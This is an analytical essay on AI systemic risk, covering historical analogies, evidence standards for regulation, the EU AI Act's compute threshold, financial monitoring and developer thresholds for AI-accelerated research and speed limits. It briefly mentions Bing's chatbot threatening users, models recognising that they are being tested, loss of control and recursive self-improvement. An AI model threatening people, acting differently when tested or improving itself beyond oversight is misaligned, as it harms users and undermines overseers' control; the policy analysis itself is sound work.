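For AI, the test can take three steps:

1. Name the chain of causes that produced the outcome in the known case.
2. Check whether each link is present, absent or unknown in the AI case.
3. List the differences that would reverse the conclusion.

A line of English and Scottish court cases shows why the last step matters. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer, whose contents the consumer had no chance to inspect. A court later applied the same principle to a firm whose careless repair caused a lift to collapse. Despite the similarities, another court refused to apply it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects.

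An analogy that only suggests a question can hold between cases that are much less alike. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers often use nuclear history as a warning, which doesn't require AI to resemble a bomb. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed, and some researchers take this as a warning against AI agreements that lock in one side's lead. That failure is a good reason to check a draft treaty for the same flaw, but a poor reason to predict that AI treaties will fail.

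### The 2008 financial crisis

| Link in 2008 | Counterpart in AI | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Many banks held similar mortgage assets | Many firms use a few models that share some errors | Yes |
| Few people knew who would bear the losses | Firms often can't see which model their suppliers use | Yes |
| Banks had borrowed heavily, so losses forced them to sell | A faulty model doesn't force its users to sell anything, but investors in AI may have borrowed | Only in the financing of AI |
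| Capital absorbed some losses, and governments could add more | Money can't undo a data leak or a wrong diagnosis | Only for losses of money |

People most often use the comparison to argue that regulators should find shared dependence before it causes trouble, and the first two links support that argument. The comparison fails on the other two. A bank with £100 of loans, £92 of debts and £8 of capital can lose £8 before it is insolvent, and a worried supervisor can tell it to hold £10 of capital. AI users have no balance sheet that lists their dependence on models, and no equivalent of capital to protect them against it.

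Nagaraj and Lee give three reasons why AI agents have no equivalent of bank capital. First, bank capital and bank losses are both measured in money, but an AI agent might leak customer records, misdirect a payment and break a rule in the same session, and there is no agreed way to express these harms as one sum. Second, capital covers a loss from any source, whereas spare staff who review an agent's decisions can't substitute for a system that reverses its mistakes. Third, a leaked secret can't be made secret again in the way that a bank can later make up lost money.

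They also prove that, for irreversible harm, no amount of spending on detection or reversal can replace prevention. The proof assumes that reviewers can't intercept the irreversible action, which seems right for an agent that acts in milliseconds but not for a payment that waits for a person's approval. Ordinary capital also still covers ordinary losses, such as those from bad loans approved by a bank's AI model.

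Much of bank supervision still applies to AI. Nagaraj and Lee think two practices carry over almost unchanged: keeping a register of agents ranked by how much damage each could do, and separating the people who build a system from those who check it. An assessor can adopt these lessons from 2008 without assuming that a bigger buffer would make the system safe.

### The dot-com crash

Lichtenberg (2026), in *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*, groups the AI boom with past manias over canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s and internet companies in 2000. In each, a real breakthrough attracted more capital than its returns could justify. This fairly describes how such booms go wrong, but it can't show how often they do, because the past examples are all booms that went wrong. If three of ten such booms had crashed, listing only those three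 would make a crash look certain.

People usually make the dot-com comparison to reassure. The crash was followed by a recession in 2001, but the banking system survived. In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said that AI might end in a similar bust but was less likely to cause a systemic crisis, according to Reuters' *AI investment boom may lead to bust, but not likely systemic crisis* (2025). By his figures, reported by Carrier Management (2025), AI-related investment had grown by less than 0.4% of American GDP since 2022, compared with 1.2% for the dot-com boom between 1995 and 2000. He also saw no "enormous links from the debt channel", though he thought a fall in AI shares could make investors more cautious generally and put non-bank lenders under stress.

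The reassurance holds only if shareholders, rather than lenders, paid for most of the boom. Within three months of Gourinchas's remarks, the funding had begun to change. In January, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2026), which serves the world's central banks, expected AI companies to rely less on their own cash and more on debt, with a rapidly growing role for private credit. It still judged the risks to financial stability moderate, but noted that share prices were far higher than debt markets implied. The same month, the IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) warned that more borrowing could amplify a shock if returns disappointed. AI companies have since borrowed heavily.

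The size of the boom is also less reassuring than it was. The IMF found that investment in information technology as a whole had reached a share of GDP broadly similar to that of the dot-com years, although it had risen more gradually. A crash would also leave behind less durable assets. Fibre-optic cable laid in the 1990s stayed useful for decades, while AI chips need frequent replacement. The IMF expects this to squeeze profits and require even more debt.

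The comparison still supports the prediction that investors may build too much too early, but not the conclusion that lenders would suffer little. Gourinchas was right about the financing he could see at the time, so the date matters to anyone repeating his view.

### Electricity and other general-purpose technologies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call these technologies "normal", meaning that even a transformative technology can remain a tool that people and institutions absorb, rather than something like a new species.

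Electricity is the standard example of how slowly a new technology can change industry. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first public power stations opened. Reaching half took roughly another twenty years. Factories had been laid out around a steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, and replacing that engine with one large motor gained little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the whole building, which many owners put off until the old equipment wore out.

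One link in this chain clearly holds for AI, which is that firms have to reorganise their work to get much out of it. This fits the British estimate of a 0.5% productivity gain in three years. Another link is weaker, because AI reaches people through phones and networks they already have. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, say that people have taken up AI faster than they did the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems every week, though adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Using a chatbot takes far less change than rebuilding a factory, so these figures don't show that firms are reorganising any faster.

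How much time faster capability growth takes off the adjustment depends on which stage it shortens. Suppose a technology takes 40 years to change the economy: 10 while it becomes good and cheap enough, and 30 while firms reorganise and retrain. If AI cuts the first stage to one year, the total is still 31 years. If AI can also do much of the reorganising and halves the second stage, the total falls to 16. Most of the disagreement is about how much AI would shorten the second stage, which nobody has measured well.

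Slow adoption could increase the risk from AI if attackers adopt it faster than defenders. A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital doesn't need to retrain staff or wait for a building to wear out, but the hospital needs time to improve its defences. A long adjustment gives the hospital's employees time to adapt while leaving its systems exposed, so the electricity comparison works much better for jobs than for software flaws. Even the legitimate users one would expect to be most cautious may not adopt AI slowly. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, argue that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, faster than operators can guard against the risks.

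### How much evidence policy should require

If comparisons can't settle the matter, a government has to decide whether to act or wait for better evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench a measure that doesn't work, but people may suffer serious harm while the government waits for conclusive data. Better science alone wouldn't remove the dilemma, because developers know things about their models that outsiders don't, a company that stops to test loses ground to its competitors, and major laws take years while models improve every month.

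Some want a high standard of proof before governments act on AI. Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of ordinary computer systems. Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, more moderately asked for strong evidence before any policy that commits a government heavily. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also appealed to empirical evidence when he vetoed an AI safety bill.

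There is good reason to worry about the term "systemic risk". Hacker and colleagues review critics of the EU's digital laws who think the term is vague enough to invite political pressure and bargaining with companies. Some call the result "risk theatre", in which paperwork creates an appearance of control. Others point out that a computer scientist and a lawyer can identify incompatible systemic risks in the same product, and that regulators have no principled way to choose between them. If any large harm can count as systemic, regulators can use the term to justify almost any rule.

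Marginal risk is worth assessing, but the answer depends on whether it is assessed for one user or for the whole system. Suppose ten banks each have their own credit model, and each model fails in 2% of years, independently of the others. They all switch to one better model that fails in 1% of years. Each bank's chance of a failure halves, so its marginal risk is negative. But the chance that all ten fail in the same year rises from practically zero to 1%. A regulator who demanded proof of marginal risk bank by bank would miss this increase and approve every switch.

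In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a high standard of proof also favours whatever is easy to measure and whatever companies choose to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Companies also have a legal reason not to write dangers down, because the documents may later be used against them in court. Some failures give no data until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986. Those missions were not strong evidence of safety, because nine successes in a row would occur 5% of the time even if the failure rate were 28%.

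Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used doubt to delay regulation. They note that five of the seventeen researchers had industry ties that the article didn't disclose. The article later acquired a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The undisclosed ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but the tobacco comparison fails the test above in one important respect. When a doctor told Congress in 1965 to wait for more evidence on smoking, large studies had already linked it to lung cancer. No comparable studies link AI to the breakdown of a system, so someone who asks for them may be stalling or may be pointing to a real gap in the evidence.

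Casper and colleagues have a better argument, which rests on the difference between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but think it is a reason to hurry with process regulation, which produces the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reports. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared, only the EU had enacted incident reporting for frontier developers as of February 2025. California has since added its own requirements.

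The two sides are closer on this point than their rhetoric suggests. The seventeen researchers also wanted a registry and incident reports, though they didn't say what regulators should do about them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise concludes that well-designed policy should help produce evidence faster. But most of the 15 measures would collect information from developers, while much of the data on systemic risk belongs to banks, hospitals and other users. A developer can describe its model in detail without knowing that forty banks would stop lending if the model failed.

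### Adapting faster or developing more slowly

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think the pace of its effects will depend more on people and organisations than on capability. They want a broad set of defences and consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected.

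Kapoor and colleagues take a position between two views. The first, which they find among both AI executives and critics who rely on slowing AI down, is that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. The second is that existing professions and rules are fixed and AI must fit around them. Their example is medicine, where clinical trials will still take years even if AI finds new drugs quickly. Enthusiasts ignore this delay, while sceptics accept it as a fixed limit. Kapoor and colleagues ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

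As evidence on the pace of AI research, they note that expert reviewers clearly rejected papers written by frontier agents, even as AI did very well on tasks with checkable answers. This supports their view that progress is uneven. It supports the claim that institutions set the pace of harm less strongly, because breaking into a computer is a task with a checkable answer.

The case for slowing development starts from the same gap between technology and institutions. Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, argue that destructive uses of a new technology are easier to find than constructive ones, because destroying is easier than building. Each technology therefore brings a period of shock that lasts until laws and customs catch up, and they think society can no longer consistently absorb these shocks. If they are right, slower development would give institutions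 more time to adapt.

Suppose each shock takes five years to absorb. If one arrives every ten years, society is usually dealing with one or none. If one arrives every two years, society is dealing with an average of 2.5 at a time. Slowing arrivals to one every five years would reduce the average to one, and so would learning to absorb each shock in two years. Resilience and slower development therefore both lower this average, and a government could do some of both.

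The two camps disagree about which of these is feasible. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can buy valuable time, but they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they worry that delay turns into defence of the status quo. They cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. Supporters of a slowdown can answer that resilience takes years to build and doesn't help against irreversible harm. Showing that capability is growing faster than control does little to help either side. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, existing safeguards may still have a comfortable margin while the gap widens, and a constant gap may already be unsafe.

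### When acting early costs less

A government can act on an unproven channel without believing that it probably exists. Let $p$ be the chance that the channel is real, $L$ the loss if it is, and $K$ the cost of a measure against it. Acting now would prevent a share $e$ of the loss. Waiting until the evidence is clear would prevent only a share $w$, but the government would then pay for the measure only if the channel was real. Acting early has the lower expected cost when

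$$(1-p)K<p\,(e-w)L$$

The left side is the money wasted if the channel does not exist, and the right side is the extra damage from waiting if it does. The table shows how likely the channel has to be before acting early is the better choice, assuming a loss of £50 billion, of which early action would prevent 60%.

| Share of the loss that later action would prevent | Measure costs £1 billion | Measure costs £10 billion |
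|---|---|---|
| None: the first clear evidence is the breakdown | 3% | 33% |
| 30% | 6% | 40% |
| 50% | 17% | 67% |
| 60%, the same as early action | Never | Never |

(In the first row, late action is pointless, so the government wouldn't pay for it and the threshold is $K/(eL)$.)

Whether to demand proof before acting depends on how burdensome the measure is and how much warning the problem would give. If a breakdown would come without warning, an easy precaution is worth taking even if there is a 95% chance that the channel doesn't exist, and waiting for proof would be a serious mistake. It is right to demand proof before taking a burdensome measure against a problem that develops slowly and visibly, even if the channel probably exists. The size of the possible loss doesn't determine whether to wait.

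A measure that is hard to repeal needs stronger evidence to justify it. If a £1 billion measure stays in force long after it has proved useless and wastes £10 billion in all, the threshold in the second row rises from 6% to 40%. An expiry date can therefore be worth as much as better evidence. Reporting rules can also be worth their cost even if they prevent no losses directly. If there is a 5% chance that the channel is real, rules that let a government notice it sooner, and so prevent 50% of the loss instead of 30%, are worth up to £500 million.

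The obvious objection is that $p$ and $L$ are guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that estimating the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI is meaningless, because there is no past data to check the estimate against. But for many decisions a rough range is enough. If credible estimates run from 8% to 30%, people can agree to take the £1 billion measure in the second row and reject the £10 billion one without agreeing on a single estimate.

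A harder problem is that a large enough $L$ will justify any measure. If the loss were £50 trillion, the 6% in the second row would fall below 0.01%, and almost any frightening story would pass. The best protection is to ask for evidence about $e$, which advocates tend to leave out. A measure that wouldn't prevent the loss isn't worth buying, however large the loss is. If a measure also causes harm, as hurried software patches can, its $K$ is higher than its budget shows.

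By these criteria, a register of which banks rely on which AI models is easy to justify early, because it costs little and, without it, banks' dependence on the same model may go unnoticed until that model fails at all of them at once. A ban on replacing staff with AI is a poor choice at present, because it would be very expensive and governments can expand support for workers as job losses appear. That judgement would change if the warning came late, as in the economic model where wages rise until shortly before they collapse.

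A general slowdown is much harder to assess. It could prevent an enormous loss, but it would also delay new medicines, and its effect depends on who takes part. If half the frontier developers paused and the rest carried on, $e$ might be close to zero.

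## Thresholds and indicators used by regulators and developers

Bank supervisors have a rule for turning a measurement into a decision. Under international guidance from 2010, they compare a country's total credit, as a share of GDP, with its long-run trend. When credit is more than 2 percentage points above the trend, the guidance suggests that banks hold extra capital, and the amount rises until the gap reaches 10 points. Supervisors can depart from the guidance, but it specifies in advance what to measure, which level matters and what normally follows, whereas schemes for AI seldom specify all three.

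### The AI Act's computing threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). For most language models, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about $9\times10^{24}$ operations, which is just under the threshold, but training it on 18 trillion tokens would exceed it.

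A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in the Act's Annex XIII such as size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. Hacker and colleagues read these rules together with the Act's definition of systemic risk and conclude that advanced capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for a model to be classified as a systemic risk, so a frontier model with near-perfect safeguards might not qualify.

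Developers of designated models must test them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out these duties in more detail, and the Commission presumes that developers who sign and follow it comply with the sections of the Act it covers. Signatories must decide in advance which risks they would accept, and must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days.

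The Code requires developers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also requires them to look for other risks, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that discrimination or mass-produced false information will get much attention in practice. The same doubt applies to a flaw that causes many banks to make the same error at once, or to a collapse in AI debt.

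The duties have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could start fining developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. When Hacker and colleagues published their paper in June 2026, the threshold was still $10^{25}$ but already under scrutiny for revision. The Commission can change it without a new law.

### What the threshold misses

Hacker and colleagues' objection that systemic risk lies in interactions rather than in single models applies to the computing threshold. A small model that approves loans at forty banks could do more damage to the financial system than a huge one that a few physicists use. The Act also refers to the "most advanced" models, so an older model can lose its classification when better ones appear, even if the same hospitals and banks still rely on it.

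The EU's Digital Services Act bases its strictest duties on reach. They apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however old their technology is. Annex XIII of the AI Act similarly presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users. But the number of users is a poor measure of exposure, because a model used by forty banks could pose a greater systemic risk than one used by 10,000 cafés, yet only the second would meet this criterion.

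Better algorithms also weaken the threshold every year. EU negotiators agreed on it in December 2023. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year since, a capability that then took $10^{25}$ operations now takes about $4\times10^{23}$, which is too few for the presumption to apply.

The threshold also leaves out the computing power that people use to run a model. Under the Act's recitals, it covers work done to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about $2\times10^{11}$ operations per token, so a thousand copies that each write a million tokens while searching for software flaws would use $2\times10^{20}$ operations, a fifty-thousandth of the threshold. Regulators therefore can't use a threshold of similar size to limit what people do with a finished model.

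Still, training compute has advantages as a first filter. The developer knows it before the model exists, it costs almost nothing to calculate, and a model can't lower it by recognising that it is being tested. Suppose companies release 300 models a year, 15 of them above the threshold, and a thorough examination costs €2 million. Examining only those 15 costs €30 million instead of €600 million. A clear cut-off can also spare small companies, as Hacker and colleagues accept. An assessor could add a second filter for models of any size that many important institutions depend on.

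### What financial authorities monitor

In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board published indicators for monitoring how financial firms adopt AI and what weaknesses result. They cover reliance on outside suppliers, markets that move together, cyber risk, and the quality of models and data. The important questions about suppliers are how critical the service is, how concentrated supply is, and how easily firms could switch. The Board found that most authorities were at an early stage of this monitoring and that differing definitions made their data hard to compare.

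The Bank of England's April 2025 framework similarly covers AI in banks' and insurers' core decisions, AI in financial markets, dependence on AI suppliers, and changes in cyber threats. These indicators are much closer to the channels of systemic risk than a count of operations. However, neither body sets a level at which anyone must act, so a worrying result may lead only to further reporting.

In November 2025 the EU's financial authorities named 19 technology companies as critical suppliers, which put them under direct oversight. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models. In Britain, the Treasury can designate critical suppliers under rules that took effect in January 2025. A year later it had designated none, and Parliament's Treasury Committee urged it to hurry. These schemes can also miss an AI developer whose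 model reaches banks through a cloud company or a software vendor.

The most important missing figure may be how many firms could switch AI suppliers at once. Suppose one supplier handles 60% of the demand for AI in finance and its nearest rival handles 30%. If the rival could expand by a fifth, it could take on another 6% of total demand, a tenth of what the first supplier handles. Each of the first supplier's customers might truthfully tell a regulator that it could switch within a day, but if they all tried at once, nine tenths of their work would be left without a supplier. To detect this shortfall, regulators would need data on suppliers' spare capacity as well as banks' plans for switching.

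### Developers' thresholds for faster research

Only developers can see early whether AI is speeding up AI research, so most thresholds for this are voluntary. Forethought proposed one in March 2025, in a note it describes as rough. It considers AI dangerous if it makes a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. Forethought says the company should pause at an earlier warning sign unless it already has strong protections, such as security that can stop a state from stealing its models and an outside body that approves major decisions.

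One warning sign is that a company makes three years' worth of progress at its old pace in only 18 months, plausibly because of AI. For a company that used to halve its training requirements every year, this means an eightfold reduction in 18 months. The long window makes a lucky streak less likely to trigger the warning, but also delays it. For example, if the pace starts at its old level and doubles every 12 months, it reaches three times that level after 19 months, and the warning comes after 20.

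Forethought allows a shorter window when AI is very likely the cause, counting one year's progress in six months as a warning. In the same example, this warning comes after 15 months and leaves four months to prepare. Forethought also proposes a second sign for sudden jumps, based on testing whether AI can do many research tasks by itself.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July sets a threshold that can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is an observed or expected doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. The company compares this rate with the rate it would expect without AI's help, and with the fastest progress it has seen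 without that help over at least three generations of models.

Anthropic's twofold threshold is higher than it looks because it applies to computing power and efficiency combined. In the policy's own example, both normally triple in a year, which gives ninefold growth, so doubling the rate of progress means 81-fold growth. If computing power still only triples, efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three normal years of software progress in one. Anthropic's threshold therefore matches Forethought's danger level, not its early warning. OpenAI's April 2025 framework set its highest level even higher, at producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months.

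On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that a day earlier the company had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. These statements can both be true because the filing concerns the company's direction, while the earlier judgement concerns one model. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

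In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. It was less certain in the private version, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, giving a central estimate of just under two and calling a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

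METR's later estimate for October was about two. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Because the threshold is exactly two, defensible methods can put Anthropic on either side of it. Anthropic was probably right to let expectations count, since waiting for a clear benchmark trend would mean acting after the research had happened. However, outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast if they haven't seen it.

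Even a correct finding that a threshold has been crossed has limited consequences. The measures Anthropic's policy lists are ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, alignment tests, better searches for ways around its safeguards, and reports with outside review, but not a pause. The policy also recommends stricter standards for the whole industry, including protection against malicious insiders as senior as the chief executive, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

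### Proposals to slow the pace

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, first called for slower capability gains in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a controlled pace at the frontier. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

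The speed limit proposed by Anthropic CEO Amodei would be a waiting period in which a new frontier model can't help build its successors. He recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 for itself, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no safety incident caused the delay. Six weeks is nearly as long as the median lead of a top model, so the delay sets Anthropic back more than the 14-day wait does.

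The faster development is, the more a waiting period slows it proportionally. If a generation takes 120 days to develop, a 14-day wait lengthens the process by at most 12%. If AI cut development to 20 days, the same wait would lengthen it by 70%, and a 75-day wait would make it almost five times as long. However fast development became, a 75-day wait would limit a company to about five generations a year, and a 14-day wait would limit it to 26.

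Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that dangerous capabilities are six generations away once self-improvement takes off, so six waits would add only 84 days. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says it may be lengthened. Even a longer wait could be avoided if it applied only to much stronger models, because a company could release a series of small improvements instead. Outsiders also can't see how a company uses a model internally, so the rule depends on evaluators inside the company.

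*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, supported the original version because it licensed independent organisations to check developers' safety plans and didn't fix technical standards in law.
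- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and test models before internal use as well as release. It is the only one that would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, or the inputs that go into new models.

A limit on capability growth would be hard to enforce. If the law allowed the time horizon to double at most once every four months, or about 122 days, a company and a regulator could use the same data to reach opposite conclusions about compliance. METR's January estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 had an interval of 107 to 161 days. Inputs such as chips are easier to count, but limiting them wouldn't prevent gains from better algorithms. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, and at the current pace the time horizon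 would grow 32-fold in that period, although the government could order emergency halts almost immediately.

Critics of such laws suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that Anthropic has faced this accusation before for supporting regulation. The charge is more plausible for some measures than for others, and judging it depends less on Amodei's motives than on which companies each rule would burden. An audit that costs $50 million would protect large developers from small rivals, because it takes half the annual revenue of a company that earns $100 million but only 0.5% for one that earns $10 billion. Legislators can reduce this problem by scaling duties to a company's size. A waiting period that covers only frontier models would instead hold back the leader while others catch up.

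### An indicator sheet

The sheet below has one row for each channel and two for the speed of progress. All the warning levels are judgements, and nobody has tested them against past failures.

| Channel | Measure | Latest value | Warning level (judgement) | Risk of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability growth | Doubling time of METR's time horizon | 3.6 months (November 2026) | Under 3 months in two successive updates | High: new test tasks or one large release can shorten it |
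| AI speeding up AI research | A leading developer's pace of progress compared with its earlier pace | About 2 times (October 2026) | 2 times, on an outside estimate | Medium: 1.4 times if other companies' models count |
| Software flaws | Time that banks and their suppliers take to repair serious flaws | No public figure | Longer than attackers need to exploit them | Low, if the measure leaves out minor flaws |
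| Outage of a shared model | Largest supplier's share of critical services, traced through vendors | No public figure; three suppliers had 44% of mentions in Britain (2024) | 30% | Medium: some users may have working backups |
| Errors in shared models | Correlation between different models' errors on real decisions | No public figure; just under 0.5 in simulated trading | 0.5 | High: hard cases can mislead good models in the same way |
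| Share prices and credit | AI companies' share of outstanding high-yield bonds | 1% (end of 2025), but 41% of new borrowing in 2026 | 10% | Medium: the borrowers may be sound |
| Job losses and defaults | Missed payments by borrowers in jobs AI can do, relative to other borrowers | No public figure | Up by a quarter in a year | High: interest rates may affect the two groups differently |
| Concentrated power | Gap between the best private model and the best open-weight one | Probably 8 months or more (May 2026) | 12 months | Medium: new models arrive in steps |

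Half the rows have no direct figure, and regulators could fill most of these gaps with data that banks and suppliers already hold. At the current doubling time, the 12-month level in the last row corresponds to the private model having a time horizon ten times as long as the open one's. The indicator for AI research has already reached its warning level, but only on METR's central estimate.

With eight indicators, some false alarms are almost inevitable. If each has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one is 57%, and the chance of two or more is 19%. A regulator would soon lose support if it took drastic action at every alarm, but it would act far too late if it waited for all eight.

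When a danger is rare, even a good indicator's alarms are usually false. Suppose a channel becomes dangerous in 5% of years, and its indicator catches 80% of those years but also gives a false alarm in 10% of the others. An alarm then has about a 30% chance of being correct. That is too low to justify breaking up a company, but high enough to require it to report its repair times or to make banks test their backup supplier. If an alarm automatically triggers a limited check of this kind, the regulator can reserve drastic measures for cases where the check confirms the danger.
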